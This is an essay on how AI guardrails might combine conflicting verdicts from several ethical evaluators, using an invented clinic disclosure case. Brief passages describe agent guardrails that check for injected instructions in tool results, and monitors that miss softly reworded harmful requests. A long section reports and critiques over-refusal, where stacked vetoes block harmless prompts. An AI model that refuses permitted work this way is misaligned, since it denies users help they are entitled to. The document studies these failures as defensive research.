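# Combining Conflicting Verdicts from Several Ethical Theories in AI Guardrails

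## What a guardrail decides, and why its ethical evaluators disagree

An AI guardrail is a component that checks what an AI system is about to output or do, then permits, changes or blocks it, or escalates it to a person. Examples in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) include lists of banned phrases, classifiers for harmful content, a second model that judges whether an output is acceptable, and monitors that inspect each action of a tool-using system and can stop the run. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a language model that compares each finished reply with lists of expected and prohibited behaviour, and can block the reply before the user sees it.

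Lists like these cover the cases their writers foresaw. For other cases, a designer may want the guardrail to draw on ethics more directly, for example by using several evaluators. Each evaluator is a model or module that gives a proposed reply a risk score from 0 (fine) to 1 (gravely wrong), based on one ethical theory. Since the evaluators will sometimes disagree, the guardrail also needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns their scores into one decision.

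Researchers have already built the components for a guardrail that combines ethical theories. *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (2026) presents a system that takes a written dilemma and returns a distribution over consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology instead of a single verdict. *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* (2026) assigns a numerical weight to each of these theories.

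### Judging one reply and choosing among several

A guardrail can have two different jobs. The first is to accept or reject a single proposed reply. Amer and colleagues model this job as a function that takes a prompt and an output and returns 1 for "block" or 0 for "pass". The function can err by blocking an acceptable output or by passing a forbidden one. A low rate of one error means little without the rate of the other, because a guard could eliminate the first error by passing everything or the second by blocking everything.

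In the second job, the guardrail must pick one of several candidate replies. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, place the two jobs in a sequence. Moral evaluation gathers the morally relevant features of each option and gives the option some standing. Moral assessment then sorts the options into permissible and impermissible, for example with a threshold. Finally, moral decision selects among the permissible options and may take into account ordinary considerations such as efficiency.

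In practice the first job is hard to do without the second. On some theories, whether an option is permissible depends on what else is available. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), for example, mostly uses "permissible" to mean that no available option is better supported by moral reasons. A guardrail that is given only one reply can't apply that definition. Also, when a guardrail blocks a reply, the user gets something else, such as a refusal or a stock message. That substitute is also an option, and a guardrail that does only the first job never scores it.

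### Three theories and one case

Consequentialism is the view that moral properties depend only on consequences. These can be the consequences of the act itself or, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, of something related to the act, such as its motive. Utilitarians, for instance, measure consequences by the welfare they contain.

Deontology judges a choice by whether it conforms to moral norms. The familiar versions described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) forbid some choices no matter how good their effects. Many deontologists also hold that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it.

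Virtue ethics starts from character and judges an act by whether it would be, for example, honest, benevolent or callous. It also emphasizes practical wisdom, the ability to see which features of a situation matter most.

The three theories overlap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), any plausible theory will have something to say about virtues, consequences and rules, and the theories differ over which of these is fundamental. Each theory is also a family of views, and *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* divides the three into 15 sub-theories. A "deontological evaluator" is therefore built on one designer's version of deontology, and only testing can show whether the model's scores are faithful to that version.

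An invented case shows how such evaluators come apart. A clinic runs an AI assistant for enquiries. A patient's sister asks it about a heritable condition. The patient has the condition and wants to keep that private, and the clinic's staff have already tried to persuade the patient to tell the family. The assistant has three candidate replies:

- D (disclose): tell the sister about the patient's diagnosis.
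- H (hint): suggest that relatives should get a test, without saying why.
- W (withhold): tell her nothing about it.

| Evaluator | Credence in the theory | D | H | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Deontological | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Virtue | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

All the numbers are inventions, and no model produced them. The blocking threshold, also an invention, is 0.5.

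The reasoning behind the scores might go as follows. For the consequentialist evaluator, the sister's health matters most. A warning could get her tested and perhaps treated in time, so silence is by far the worst option. The deontological evaluator gives D a high score because disclosure breaks a confidence, while W only omits a warning. The virtue evaluator puts no option over the threshold, but it scores H highest because a hint is neither frank with the sister nor fully loyal to the patient. No evaluator rates H the best option, and none scores it above 0.5.

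Clinical geneticists know this dilemma well, and not all their rules agree. In Australia, *Clinicians’ discretion to contact patients’ at‐risk relatives about their genetic risk* considers a similar hypothetical case and concludes that the doctor could lawfully tell the patient's sister that she may be at risk, even without the patient's consent. In Britain, the regulator, the General Medical Council, tells doctors to balance care for the patient against protecting another person from serious harm. It adds that they should not identify the patient when contacting relatives, as BSGM's *What do I need to know about the sharing of genetic information?* reports. This advice is close to H. A High Court ruling summarised in FICM's *Disclosure of genetic information to a relative without a patient’s consent* recognised a duty to balance the relative's interest in knowing against confidentiality,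 but not a free-standing duty to disclose.

H also has a practical weakness. *Cascade counselling and testing. Recommendations of the European Society of Human Genetics* warns that a general warning may not really be anonymous, because families are small and relatives can often infer whose result prompted it. A sister who is already asking about the condition would probably work it out quickly. This is one reason a deontological evaluator might give H a middling score rather than a low one.

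W needs the most care because it looks like a refusal, and a refusal is easily mistaken for making no decision. The sister may go without a test she needed. Amer and colleagues argue that anyone who counts the harm an answer might do must also count the harm that might come from withholding it. Their argument concerns what a safety assessment must include; it is not a finding that a particular filter has done damage. Patients in Singapore, interviewed for *Irresponsible Not to Share Such Important Information*, felt that keeping genetic risk information from relatives would be a moral failure, and they raised the subject of responsibility unprompted. They were talking about their own duties, not a clinic's, but the loss to the relative is the same.

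Suppose a guardrail evaluates only D and blocks it because its deontological score is 0.80. If the assistant then says nothing, the result is in effect W, which has the highest single score in the table.

### Credence, choiceworthiness and what the scores mean

The second column of the table lists credences, which are the probabilities or weights that someone gives to the theories and which sum to 1. They represent moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral claims are true. This uncertainty can remain even when every relevant fact is known. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has £20 and knows exactly what it would achieve if she spent it on bed nets against malaria. She may still not know whether it is permissible to spend it on a restaurant meal instead, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

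Some philosophers deny that credences in moral theories should affect decisions at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this view externalism. It holds that what one ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on one's beliefs about the facts, but not on one's beliefs about morality. Brian Weatherson argues that sensitivity to one's own moral beliefs shows a fetishistic concern with rightness as such. Elizabeth Harman argues that it would make moral ignorance an excuse. Both arguments concern people's motives and blameworthiness, and it is hard to see how they would apply to a filter. Brian Hedden's argument carries over more easily. He argues that any rule using moral credences must compare amounts of value across theories, which nobody can do. The usual reply to externalists is that we cannot easily find out which principles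 are true and have to act anyway, as a designer who must ship a guardrail this year does.

Besides its credence, each theory contributes an assessment of the options. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option, taking all the theory's reasons into account. The more choiceworthy an option is, the lower its risk score. Theories differ in how much information their assessments contain.

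An ordinal theory only ranks options, so if a function CW represents its ranking, any strictly increasing transformation of CW represents it equally well. Some deontological views may be ordinal. They might rank W above H and H above D without specifying how much worse D is. In that case, the scores 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80 show only the order of the options.

A cardinal theory also measures how large the differences are. The basic kind uses an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius, which fixes the ratios between differences but leaves the unit and zero point arbitrary. If CW represents such a theory, so does k·CW + c, for any positive k and any c. A ratio scale also fixes the zero point, so only k can vary.

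Under these definitions, the consequentialist scores of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.90 could be halved to 0.05, 0.225 and 0.45 and still describe a cardinal theory equally well, on either kind of scale. The options keep their order, and the step from H to W is still 9/7 of the step from D to H. But W now scores below 0.5 and would pass. A threshold therefore works only if somebody has fixed what 0.5 means for each evaluator, and the theory itself may not supply that. Deciding whether a 0.90 from one evaluator is worse than a 0.80 from another is harder still.

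### Where the disagreement comes from

The consequentialist evaluator gives W a 0.90 and the deontological evaluator gives it a 0.20. The gap may come from different factual assumptions rather than a conflict between the two theories. For example, one score may be based on the assumption that the condition is treatable, and the other on a reading of the sister's message in which she already has her own test result. In that case at least one score is based on a misreading of the case, and the remedy is to check the facts or repair the evaluator. The credences should stay the same, because a theory does not become less plausible when a model applies it to the wrong situation.

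If the evaluators agree on the facts but still reach different verdicts, the disagreement comes from their ethical theories, and more information about the condition will not resolve it. Rules such as weighing, voting and vetoes exist for this situation.

Baum and Slavkovik make the same distinction between descriptive and moral uncertainty. *Accounting for Context* (2026) adds that a lack of information affects some theories more than others. Uncertainty about remote consequences matters a great deal to a utilitarian calculation but may hardly matter to a rule about confidentiality. Consequentialist theories also work poorly when time and computing resources are short. The paper concludes that a system should consider both the credences and how well each theory can be applied in the context. This seems right as a point about reliability, but a weight lowered because consequences are hard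 to forecast no longer measures how likely consequentialism is to be true.

The third possibility is that the people consulted disagree. The clinic might survey patients, relatives and staff, and train its evaluators on the answers. The respondents could disagree because they hold different moral views, believe different things about the condition, or stand to lose different things, as a patient and a patient's sister might. Combining their answers is a problem in social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. This raises questions that do not arise when combining theories, such as who gets a say.

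Baum and Slavkovik distinguish three kinds of aggregation. Value aggregation combines considerations such as privacy and health into one evaluation, uncertainty aggregation combines evaluations across possible facts and possible moral theories, and choice aggregation combines people's rankings. Their main argument is that choice aggregation cannot replace the other two. They say much alignment research uses people's preferences to get around unresolved moral disputes. But someone still has to decide whose preferences count, how to measure them and which procedure to use, and they argue that those decisions need their own moral justification.

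Suppose most respondents to the clinic's survey favour disclosure. One may still think that the patient's refusal should not be treated as one vote among many, because the information is the patient's own. Baum and Slavkovik discuss a condition of this sort, which the economist Amartya Sen called liberalism. It holds that some matters belong to particular individuals and not to the collective. Whether the patient's diagnosis is such a matter is a moral question that counting survey responses cannot settle. Consultation can still be useful, and Baum and Slavkovik do not reject it. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not test how consulted systems behave.

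They also call aggregation "a normative decision in its own right", and their worked example supports this claim better than their general argument does. In the example, a content moderation system must censor or leave up a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. Three features matter: the photograph shows a naked child, it is in the public domain, and it is a historical document. Censoring the post scores favourably on the first feature, neutrally on the second and unfavourably on the third. Leaving it up scores unfavourably on the first and favourably on the other two. If the rule requires at least two favourable marks, only leaving the post up is permissible. If a single unfavourable mark rules an option out, neither option is permissible, and the system needs a fallback, such as taking the least objectionable option or asking a person.

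## Letting the strictest evaluator decide

The simplest way to turn several risk scores into one decision is to go by the worst of them. Under the max-risk rule, an option's risk is the highest score that any evaluator gives it, and the guardrail blocks the option if that score exceeds the threshold. For an option a with scores r₁(a), …, rₙ(a) and a threshold t:

R(a) = max(r₁(a), …, rₙ(a)); block a if R(a) > t.

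The highest score exceeds t exactly when at least one score does. Any evaluator can therefore veto an option by scoring it above t, however low the other scores are.

In the clinic case, D (disclose) gets its highest score, 0.80, from the deontological evaluator, and W (withhold) gets its highest, 0.90, from the consequentialist one. All three evaluators give H (hint) 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail blocks D and W and allows H. If it has to choose one option instead of filtering them, it picks the one with the lowest maximum score, which is again H.

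H wins because no evaluator scores it as very bad, although it is no theory's first choice. The credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 do not affect the result.

### The rule in a working guardrail

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this rule to AI agents, which call tools and exchange messages as well as write text. Several checks examine each event, including one for malicious instructions hidden in a tool's results and one for tool calls that the user's request does not support. The guardrail then allows the event, allows it but sends the agent feedback so that it can correct its course ("reflection"), pauses it until the user approves it ("confirmation"), or blocks it. When the checks lead to different decisions, the guardrail applies the most restrictive one.

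The paper favors this rule because it is deterministic and avoids adding another model to make the final decision. These are good engineering reasons, but they are not specific to choosing the strictest verdict, since a majority vote is also deterministic and needs no extra model.

Across six benchmarks, the guardrail cut the success rate of attacks on an agent running GPT-5.6-Terra from 27.1% to 4.8%. For this agent and the two others tested, performance on harmless tasks stayed within the margin of error of performance without the guardrail. So a guardrail can follow the strictest verdict without making a system much less useful. It is unclear how much the strictest-verdict rule contributed to these results, because the ablation experiments switched groups of checks on and off but did not vary the rule.

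The checks also differ from ethical evaluators in that they mostly look for different things. In one test, an agent's request grew from a quiz task for one student into access to every student's records. The checks inside the agent and the structural checks on routes and formats let it pass, but a check on message content blocked it. A veto makes sense there because the other checks had made no finding about the problem it caught. Ethical evaluators that disagree about D have all answered the same question, whether D is wrong, and they can't all be right.

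### The case for caution

The main argument for the max-risk rule is that some mistakes may be worse than others. Nobody can take back a diagnosis that the assistant wrongly disclosed, but if the assistant wrongly withholds one, the clinic can often still tell the sister next week.

Suppose that only the deontological evaluator scores an option above the threshold, that the credence in deontology is 0.35, and that wrongly permitting the option would be C times as bad as wrongly blocking it. Blocking then has the lower expected loss if 0.35 × C is greater than 0.65, so C must be above about 1.9. If only the virtue evaluator objects, with credence 0.25, C must be above 3. For a theory with credence 0.01, it must be above 99.

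Many designers would accept a ratio of 2 or 3 for a medical disclosure. But the max-risk rule gives the same veto to a theory with credence 0.01, or even 0.0001. Anyone defending the rule solely by how bad each error is would have to hold that wrongful permission is worse by whatever factor the least plausible theory requires. The rule therefore resembles fanaticism, which a later section covers, except that a theory needs only a score just above the threshold, not enormous stakes, to exercise its veto.

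Some evaluation systems give priority to catching violations. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, in which several evaluator models judge each response. MLCommons considered several ways of combining their labels, and prioritized repeatable results and a low rate of violations wrongly marked as acceptable. It keeps the rule secret so that developers can't tune their models to it, which means outsiders can't tell whether the rule is a veto.

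The second argument is that the rule needs no credences, so a designer doesn't have to defend the figure of 0.35 for deontology. The rule is also fairly easy to justify to the people it affects. Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, calls it maximin, under which a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst assessment is best. He points out that the decision-maker can defend the choice by citing the substantive reasons against the alternatives. The clinic could say that it blocked D because disclosure would break a confidence.

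### An older dispute about the safer course

Catholic theologians in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries argued over a similar rule for cases where it is doubtful whether a moral law forbids an act. Under tutiorism, from the Latin for "safer", a person had to obey the law. In its strict form, as the New Catholic Dictionary's *Tutiorism* (1910) explains, this applied even if the opinion in favour of liberty was very probable. Probabilism, which Bartolomé de Medina formulated in 1577, allowed a person to act on an opinion with serious support, even if the contrary opinion was more probable.

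Strict tutiorism closely resembles the max-risk rule, because under both, one objection is enough to reject an option. Probabilism is close to the opposite rule, which passes an option if at least one credible evaluator scores it at or below the threshold. In the clinic case, that opposite rule would pass all three options, because their lowest scores are 0.10 for D, 0.45 for H and 0.20 for W.

The Church condemned laxism, which let people act on an opinion with only slight support, in 1679, and strict tutiorism, the opposite extreme, in 1690. A milder tutiorism survived, which allowed the less safe course if the opinion in its favour was "most probable". The encyclopedia entry *Tutiorism* reports that theologians now reject this too, on the ground that it would mean God had imposed "an intolerable burden on mankind". The New Catholic Dictionary, which is hardly neutral about the movement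 it blames, says that many people, especially in France, stayed away from the sacraments or seldom received them, on the ground that they were unworthy. The harm it describes is familiar from other rules that are meant to protect people but keep them from something they need.

The comparison fails in one respect, because the theologians assumed that one course, usually holding back from the doubtful act, was the safe one. In the clinic, holding back is W, which the consequentialist evaluator scores at 0.90.

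### When no option is safe

A small change to the case makes the guardrail block every option. Suppose the deontological evaluator gives more weight to the risk that a hint reveals the diagnosis, and raises its score for H from 0.45 to 0.60. The highest scores are now 0.80 for D, 0.60 for H and 0.90 for W, all too high for the guardrail to permit.

When no reply passes, the assistant still has to do something, and a stock refusal amounts to W, the option with the highest risk. Designers can avoid this by scoring the refusal along with the other replies and choosing the option with the lowest maximum risk, here H at 0.60. They could also refer the case to a person, as a later section describes.

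Dilemmas become far more common if the evaluators call an option "permissible" only when no available option is better, as MacAskill and colleagues usually do. In the original clinic case, the consequentialist evaluator would then permit only D and the other two would permit only W, so nothing passes if each has a veto. Van de Poel notes that dividing options into permissible and impermissible is natural for deontological theories but more artificial for utilitarianism. A designer who uses vetoes must therefore draw that line for theories that may not contain one.

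The scores raise a similar problem, because the max-risk rule compares their levels across theories. It treats 0.90 from the consequentialist evaluator as worse than 0.80 from the deontological one, and somebody has to justify that. The rule still needs less comparability between theories than averaging does, because the sizes of the differences between scores do not matter. If a designer squares every score and the threshold, the rule blocks the same options and prefers the same one.

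If the designer halved the consequentialist scores, as in the earlier example, W would pass and tie with H for best option, at 0.45.

Van de Poel raises this objection too, and his own example also shows what can happen when a rule ignores credences. A government must choose between no lockdown, a partial lockdown and a full lockdown during the COVID-19 pandemic. It has a credence of 0.5 in a theory of social justice, 0.3 in utilitarianism and 0.2 in libertarianism. In this example higher numbers are better:

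| Option | Social justice | Utilitarianism | Libertarianism | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 10 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Partial lockdown | 20 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Full lockdown | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin selects the no-lockdown option, because its worst score is higher than the worst score of either lockdown. The theory with the highest credence ranks that option last. Libertarianism determines the result, though its credence is only 0.2, because its scores for the two lockdowns are so low.

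### How vetoes add up

Even without any real moral disagreement, vetoes lead to overcaution, because evaluators make mistakes. Call an option acceptable if every theory, correctly applied, would put it at or below the threshold. Suppose each evaluator wrongly scores 5% of acceptable options above the threshold, and that these mistakes are independent. An acceptable option gets past one evaluator with probability 0.95 and past n evaluators with probability 0.95ⁿ. The guardrail therefore wrongly blocks a share of 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

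- with three evaluators, 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%;
- with fifteen evaluators, 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

Fifteen is not a fanciful number: a designer could build an evaluator for each sub-theory in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*.

The assumption of 5% is also realistic for existing guards, although those look for harmful content rather than apply ethical theories. In the tests for *PGuard* (2026), versions of a guard model blocked on average between 3.69% and 5.05% of harmless text queries from real-world traffic. The assumption of independence is weaker. Without it, as *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out, the combined rate can lie anywhere between the highest individual rate and the sum of all the rates. For fifteen evaluators at 5%, the range is 5% to 75%.

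Adding evaluators can't lower the combined rate, because adding a number to a list never lowers the list's maximum. A new evaluator may block more options but can't unblock any, so adding a virtue evaluator won't soften the effect of a rigid deontological one.

Taking the maximum score also makes the guardrail too strict on average, even when each evaluator is accurate on average. Suppose that 0.45 is the right score for H on all three theories, and that each evaluator is as likely to err upwards as downwards, independently of the others. The maximum is too low only if all three err downwards, which happens one time in eight. The other seven times, the guardrail overestimates the risk of H.

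The worst-calibrated evaluator causes the most wrongful blocks. If two evaluators each wrongly block 5% of acceptable options and a third wrongly blocks 30%, the combined rate is about 37%, assuming their errors are independent. Making the first two perfect would only lower it to 30%.

Differences at least this large occur in practice. *WAtcher* (2026) tested ten AI judges on whether a robot's movements were dangerous. On questions about a knife and a hand, eight judges caught every hazard, but seven of those eight also flagged at least 86% of the safe cases because they reacted to the knife and not to the hand's position. The eighth flagged 14%. A veto panel that included any of the seven would therefore block at least 86% of the safe cases. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models and found that the ShieldGemma series and LlamaGuard-2 blocked safe content much more often than they missed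 unsafe content.

The effect appears with only two layers. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a filter called Jev in front of a language model that could also refuse prompts itself. On a set of safe prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated caution, the filter blocked 24 and the model refused three more. On harmful prompts, the filter helped cut the share that got an answer from 73.2% to 2.4%.

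In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a larger stack, with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and counted how often harmless prompts failed to get an answer. On 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones, the bare model refused 8%, and the rates for single safeguards ran from 8% to 39%. At least one safeguard led to a refusal on 60% of the prompts, but the full stack refused 83%. On 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a test designed to provoke needless refusals, the stack refused all but two.

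For a panel of ethical evaluators, the more relevant figure is 60%, the refusal rate that a pure veto would produce from the seven safeguards' separate results. The rate rose to 83% because the safeguards interacted when combined. Two of them changed how the model generated its reply, and the full stack refused 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. Evaluators that only score a finished reply would not interact this way. The 60% is also lower than the 81% expected if the safeguards had made mistakes independently, because they often refused the same prompts. Both test sets consist of unusually difficult prompts, so refusal rates on ordinary traffic would be lower.

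### Stricter conditions for a veto

One response to overcaution is to keep the vetoes but give each evaluator its own threshold, so that the guardrail blocks an option if rᵢ(a) > tᵢ for any evaluator i. This helps with comparability, since a score of 0.5 no longer has to mean the same thing for every theory. It also lets the designer limit the total rate of wrongful blocks. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* gives two standard corrections for setting each evaluator's share of that total. The Bonferroni correction keeps the total at or below α by limiting each of k evaluators to a rate of α/k, whether or not their mistakes are independent. If they are independent, the Šidák correction allows a slightly higher rate, 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k). For a total of 5%, both give about 1.7% per evaluator with three evaluators and about 0.3% with fifteen.

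Higher thresholds let more wrongful options through, which can cancel the benefit of having several evaluators. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven safety monitors on 344 harmful requests that a model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. With every monitor set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, the best one missed 153 of the requests. The best pair, with a veto for each monitor, missed 108 but flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts. When Karne loosened the best single monitor to 1.8% as well, it missed 116, so most of the pair's advantage came from flagging more prompts. When the combined flag rate was held at 1%, no pair with vetoes did better than the best single monitor, and all seven together did worse, missing 184.

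The thresholds may also not work as intended on new material. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one of their safeguards, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to block 1% of general instructions. It then blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their benchmark. Similarly, if a designer calibrates a deontological evaluator on everyday office requests, it will probably block more harmless questions about genetic tests than the designer intended.

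Another reply is to require more than one objection. Under a k-of-n rule, the guardrail blocks an option only if at least k of the n evaluators score it above the threshold. The max-risk rule is the case where k = 1. If each evaluator wrongly objects to 5% of acceptable options, independently of the others, the rates of wrongful blocks are as follows:

| Objections required | 3 evaluators | 15 evaluators |
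|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 53.7% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 17.1% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 3.6% |

A larger panel can be an advantage here, as long as k, the number of objections required, grows with it. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) bounds the false-alarm rate of a system in which the layers of a language model vote on whether a text contains an attack. If each of the n voters has a false-alarm rate of at most β and the voters are approximately independent, the panel's rate is at most exp(−2n(k/n − β)²). This bound shrinks exponentially as n grows, provided k/n stays above β. With 8 objections required from 15 voters and a β of 5%, it is below 0.1%.

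Real judges fall well short of this because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *WAtcher*, at least eight of the ten robot-safety judges missed the same 26 of 100 hazards, and at least eight flagged the same 9 of 200 safe cases. Any rule requiring three to eight objections to block a case would therefore have missed at least 26 hazards and blocked at least 9 safe cases.

*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) compared a one-judge veto with a majority vote. Three language models read a factual claim and the evidence on it, then labelled the claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. Under the veto, a single vote for "conflicting" stopped the panel from declaring the claim supported or refuted. On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, the veto raised the share that the panel labelled correctly from 0.773 to 0.893, a gain of 18 claims. On 100 claims whose evidence pointed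 one way, it lowered that share from 0.780 to 0.670, a loss of 11 claims. Whether the veto is better overall depends on how common each kind of claim is and how serious each kind of mistake is.

Xu also looked at why the majority had gone wrong. In 27 cases with a full set of votes, the panel declared a claim supported or refuted although the evidence conflicted. In 14 of them, all three judges made the same mistake, which no veto could have prevented. In the other 13, one judge voted for a label that took neither side, and the other two outvoted it. The judges were checking facts against a dataset's labels, which Xu did not independently validate. Still, the 13 split cases show that although a lone objection may be a mistake, a k-of-n rule risks overruling the only judge that got the case right.

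With ethical evaluators, a lone objection may also be a correct report of what one theory implies. In the original clinic case, only the deontological evaluator objects to D and only the consequentialist evaluator objects to W. A rule that blocks an option only when two of the three evaluators object would pass all three options and leave the assistant to choose between them on other grounds. If the designer then replaced the consequentialist evaluator with two evaluators for similar sub-theories, W would get two objections and the guardrail would block it, although nobody had learned anything new about the case. Counting objections also ignores how serious they are. Two scores of 0.51 would block an option, while a single 0.90 would not.

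## Averaging scores and maximising expected choiceworthiness

An average takes every evaluator into account without giving any of them a veto. The credence-weighted mean multiplies each evaluator's risk score by the credence in its theory and adds up the results. For D (disclose), in the clinic case, the sum is:

0.40 × 0.10 + 0.35 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.42.

The same calculation gives 0.45 for H (hint) and 0.505 for W (withhold). With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail passes D and H and blocks W. If it must choose one reply, it picks D, which the max-risk rule would block. The deontological score of 0.80 accounts for two thirds of D's mean, but the other two scores are low enough to keep the mean under the threshold.

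W is over the threshold by only 0.005, and D leads H by only 0.03. Moving a little over 0.04 of credence from consequentialism to deontology would put H ahead of D.

### Chance of being wrong and degree of wrongness

The meaning of the 0.42 depends on what the evaluators' scores measure. Suppose each score is the chance that the option is wrong if the evaluator's theory is true. The mean is then the overall chance that the option is wrong, which is 42% for D. That figure doesn't measure how wrong D would be. If the scores measure how wrong the option is, as in the clinic's table, the mean is an expected severity. Picking the option with the lowest expected severity amounts to maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC).

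The two averages can favour different options. Suppose the clinic's assistant also orders supplies, and must choose between a cheap product tested on animals and an equally good but dearer one with no animal testing. The designer has a credence of 0.8 in a theory on which animals don't matter morally, so that buying the dearer product slightly wastes money meant for patients. The remaining 0.2 goes to a theory on which supporting the animal tests is gravely wrong. These numbers are invented too:

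| Option | Severity if animals don't matter (0.8) | Severity if animals matter (0.2) | Chance of being wrong | Expected severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap product | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Dearer product | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

The cheap product is only a quarter as likely to be wrong as the more expensive one, but the wrong would be nine times as bad, so its expected severity is higher. A guardrail that averaged probabilities and used a threshold of 0.5 would block the more expensive product for a wrong that neither theory treats as serious.

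Classifiers usually output probabilities, so a designer can easily average those by mistake instead of choiceworthiness scores. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, combined three models in an early implementation of MEC. The deontological model outputs the probability that an action is permissible. The utilitarian model outputs a score that is not a probability, and the virtue model selects the character trait that best fits the action and outputs a score for how positive or negative the trait word is. The paper warns that a probability "is not a choiceworthiness itself" and proposes using the outputs for ordinal theories only as rankings. This avoids treating a classifier's high confidence that an action is wrong as a sign that the wrong is grave, but it also discards the sizes of the differences between actions, which MEC needs.

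### The MEC formula

For an option a, and theories T₁ to Tₙ with credences C(Tᵢ) and choiceworthiness functions CWᵢ, the expected choiceworthiness is:

EC(a) = C(T₁) × CW₁(a) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(a).

MEC selects the option with the highest EC. A higher risk score means lower choiceworthiness, so in the clinic case each CWᵢ(a) is −rᵢ(a), and the EC values are −0.42 for D, −0.45 for H and −0.505 for W.

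*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) gives the example of a lottery winner who will give money either to a malaria charity or to relatives. An impartial theory, with credence 0.4, values these options at 1000 and 10. A family-centred theory, with credence 0.6, values them at 40 and 60. The charity's expected choiceworthiness is 0.4 × 1000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and the family's is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40. MEC selects the charity, although the winner thinks the family-centred theory is more likely to be true, because the options differ by 990 on the impartial theory and by only 20 on the family-centred one. Comparing these differences makes sense only if the theories share a unit, which is the subject of the next section.

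Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) ranks options and has no threshold. If the designer lowered every consequentialist score in the clinic case by 0.05, all three means would fall by 0.02 and the ranking would stay the same. But W's mean would drop to 0.485, and the guardrail would no longer block it. W is therefore blocked because of the threshold, not because of MEC. To apply MEC to a single proposed reply, a guardrail has to score the substitute as well and compare the two.

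### Why not follow the most probable theory?

In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) defend maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) for cases where every theory measures how much better one option is than another and those differences can be compared across theories. Much of their argument is against two simpler rules that don't need such comparisons.

My Favourite Theory is the rule of doing what the most credible theory permits. In the clinic case that theory is consequentialism, with a credence of 0.40, so the guardrail would pick D without consulting the other two evaluators. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argues that the rule gives consistent choices over time and that its main rivals either fail to do so or need a non-arbitrary way to compare theories.

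MacAskill and Ord's main objection is that the result depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the clinic's designer replaces the consequentialist evaluator with two evaluators for closely related sub-theories, each with a credence of 0.20 and the same scores as before. Deontology, at 0.35, is now the favourite, so the guardrail switches from D to W even though nobody has changed their mind. The weighted mean stays the same, because the two credences of 0.20 add up to the original 0.40.

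Gustafsson and Torpman count two views as versions of one theory only if the agent is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and Ord reply with the case of Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. The versions differ slightly over how much extra weight to give, but all 98 forbid a certain unequal distribution that utilitarianism permits. Under Gustafsson and Torpman's rule, utilitarianism is still Tracy's most credible theory, so she should choose the distribution even though she is almost certain that it is wrong.

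Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, thinks this reply fails. The reply assumes either that people should do whatever is most likely to be right, which causes its own problems, or that the 98 versions belong together. If they belong together, there is a natural way to count theories after all, and My Favourite Theory can use it. This is a logically fair answer to the objection, but it doesn't help a designer decide whether to build three evaluators or fifteen.

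In the same paper, however, Gustafsson gives up the rule for a different reason. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories and expects news that will raise its credence in one of them to, say, 0.6, but doesn't know which. After the news, the agent must choose between a bold option, worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other, and a safe option, worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, the agent chooses the bold option whichever theory the news favours.

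Before the news arrives, there is a 0.6 chance that it will favour the true theory, whichever that is. By that theory's measure, always being bold has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always being safe is worth 4. The agent's policy of always being bold therefore has a worse expected result than always being safe, whichever theory is true.

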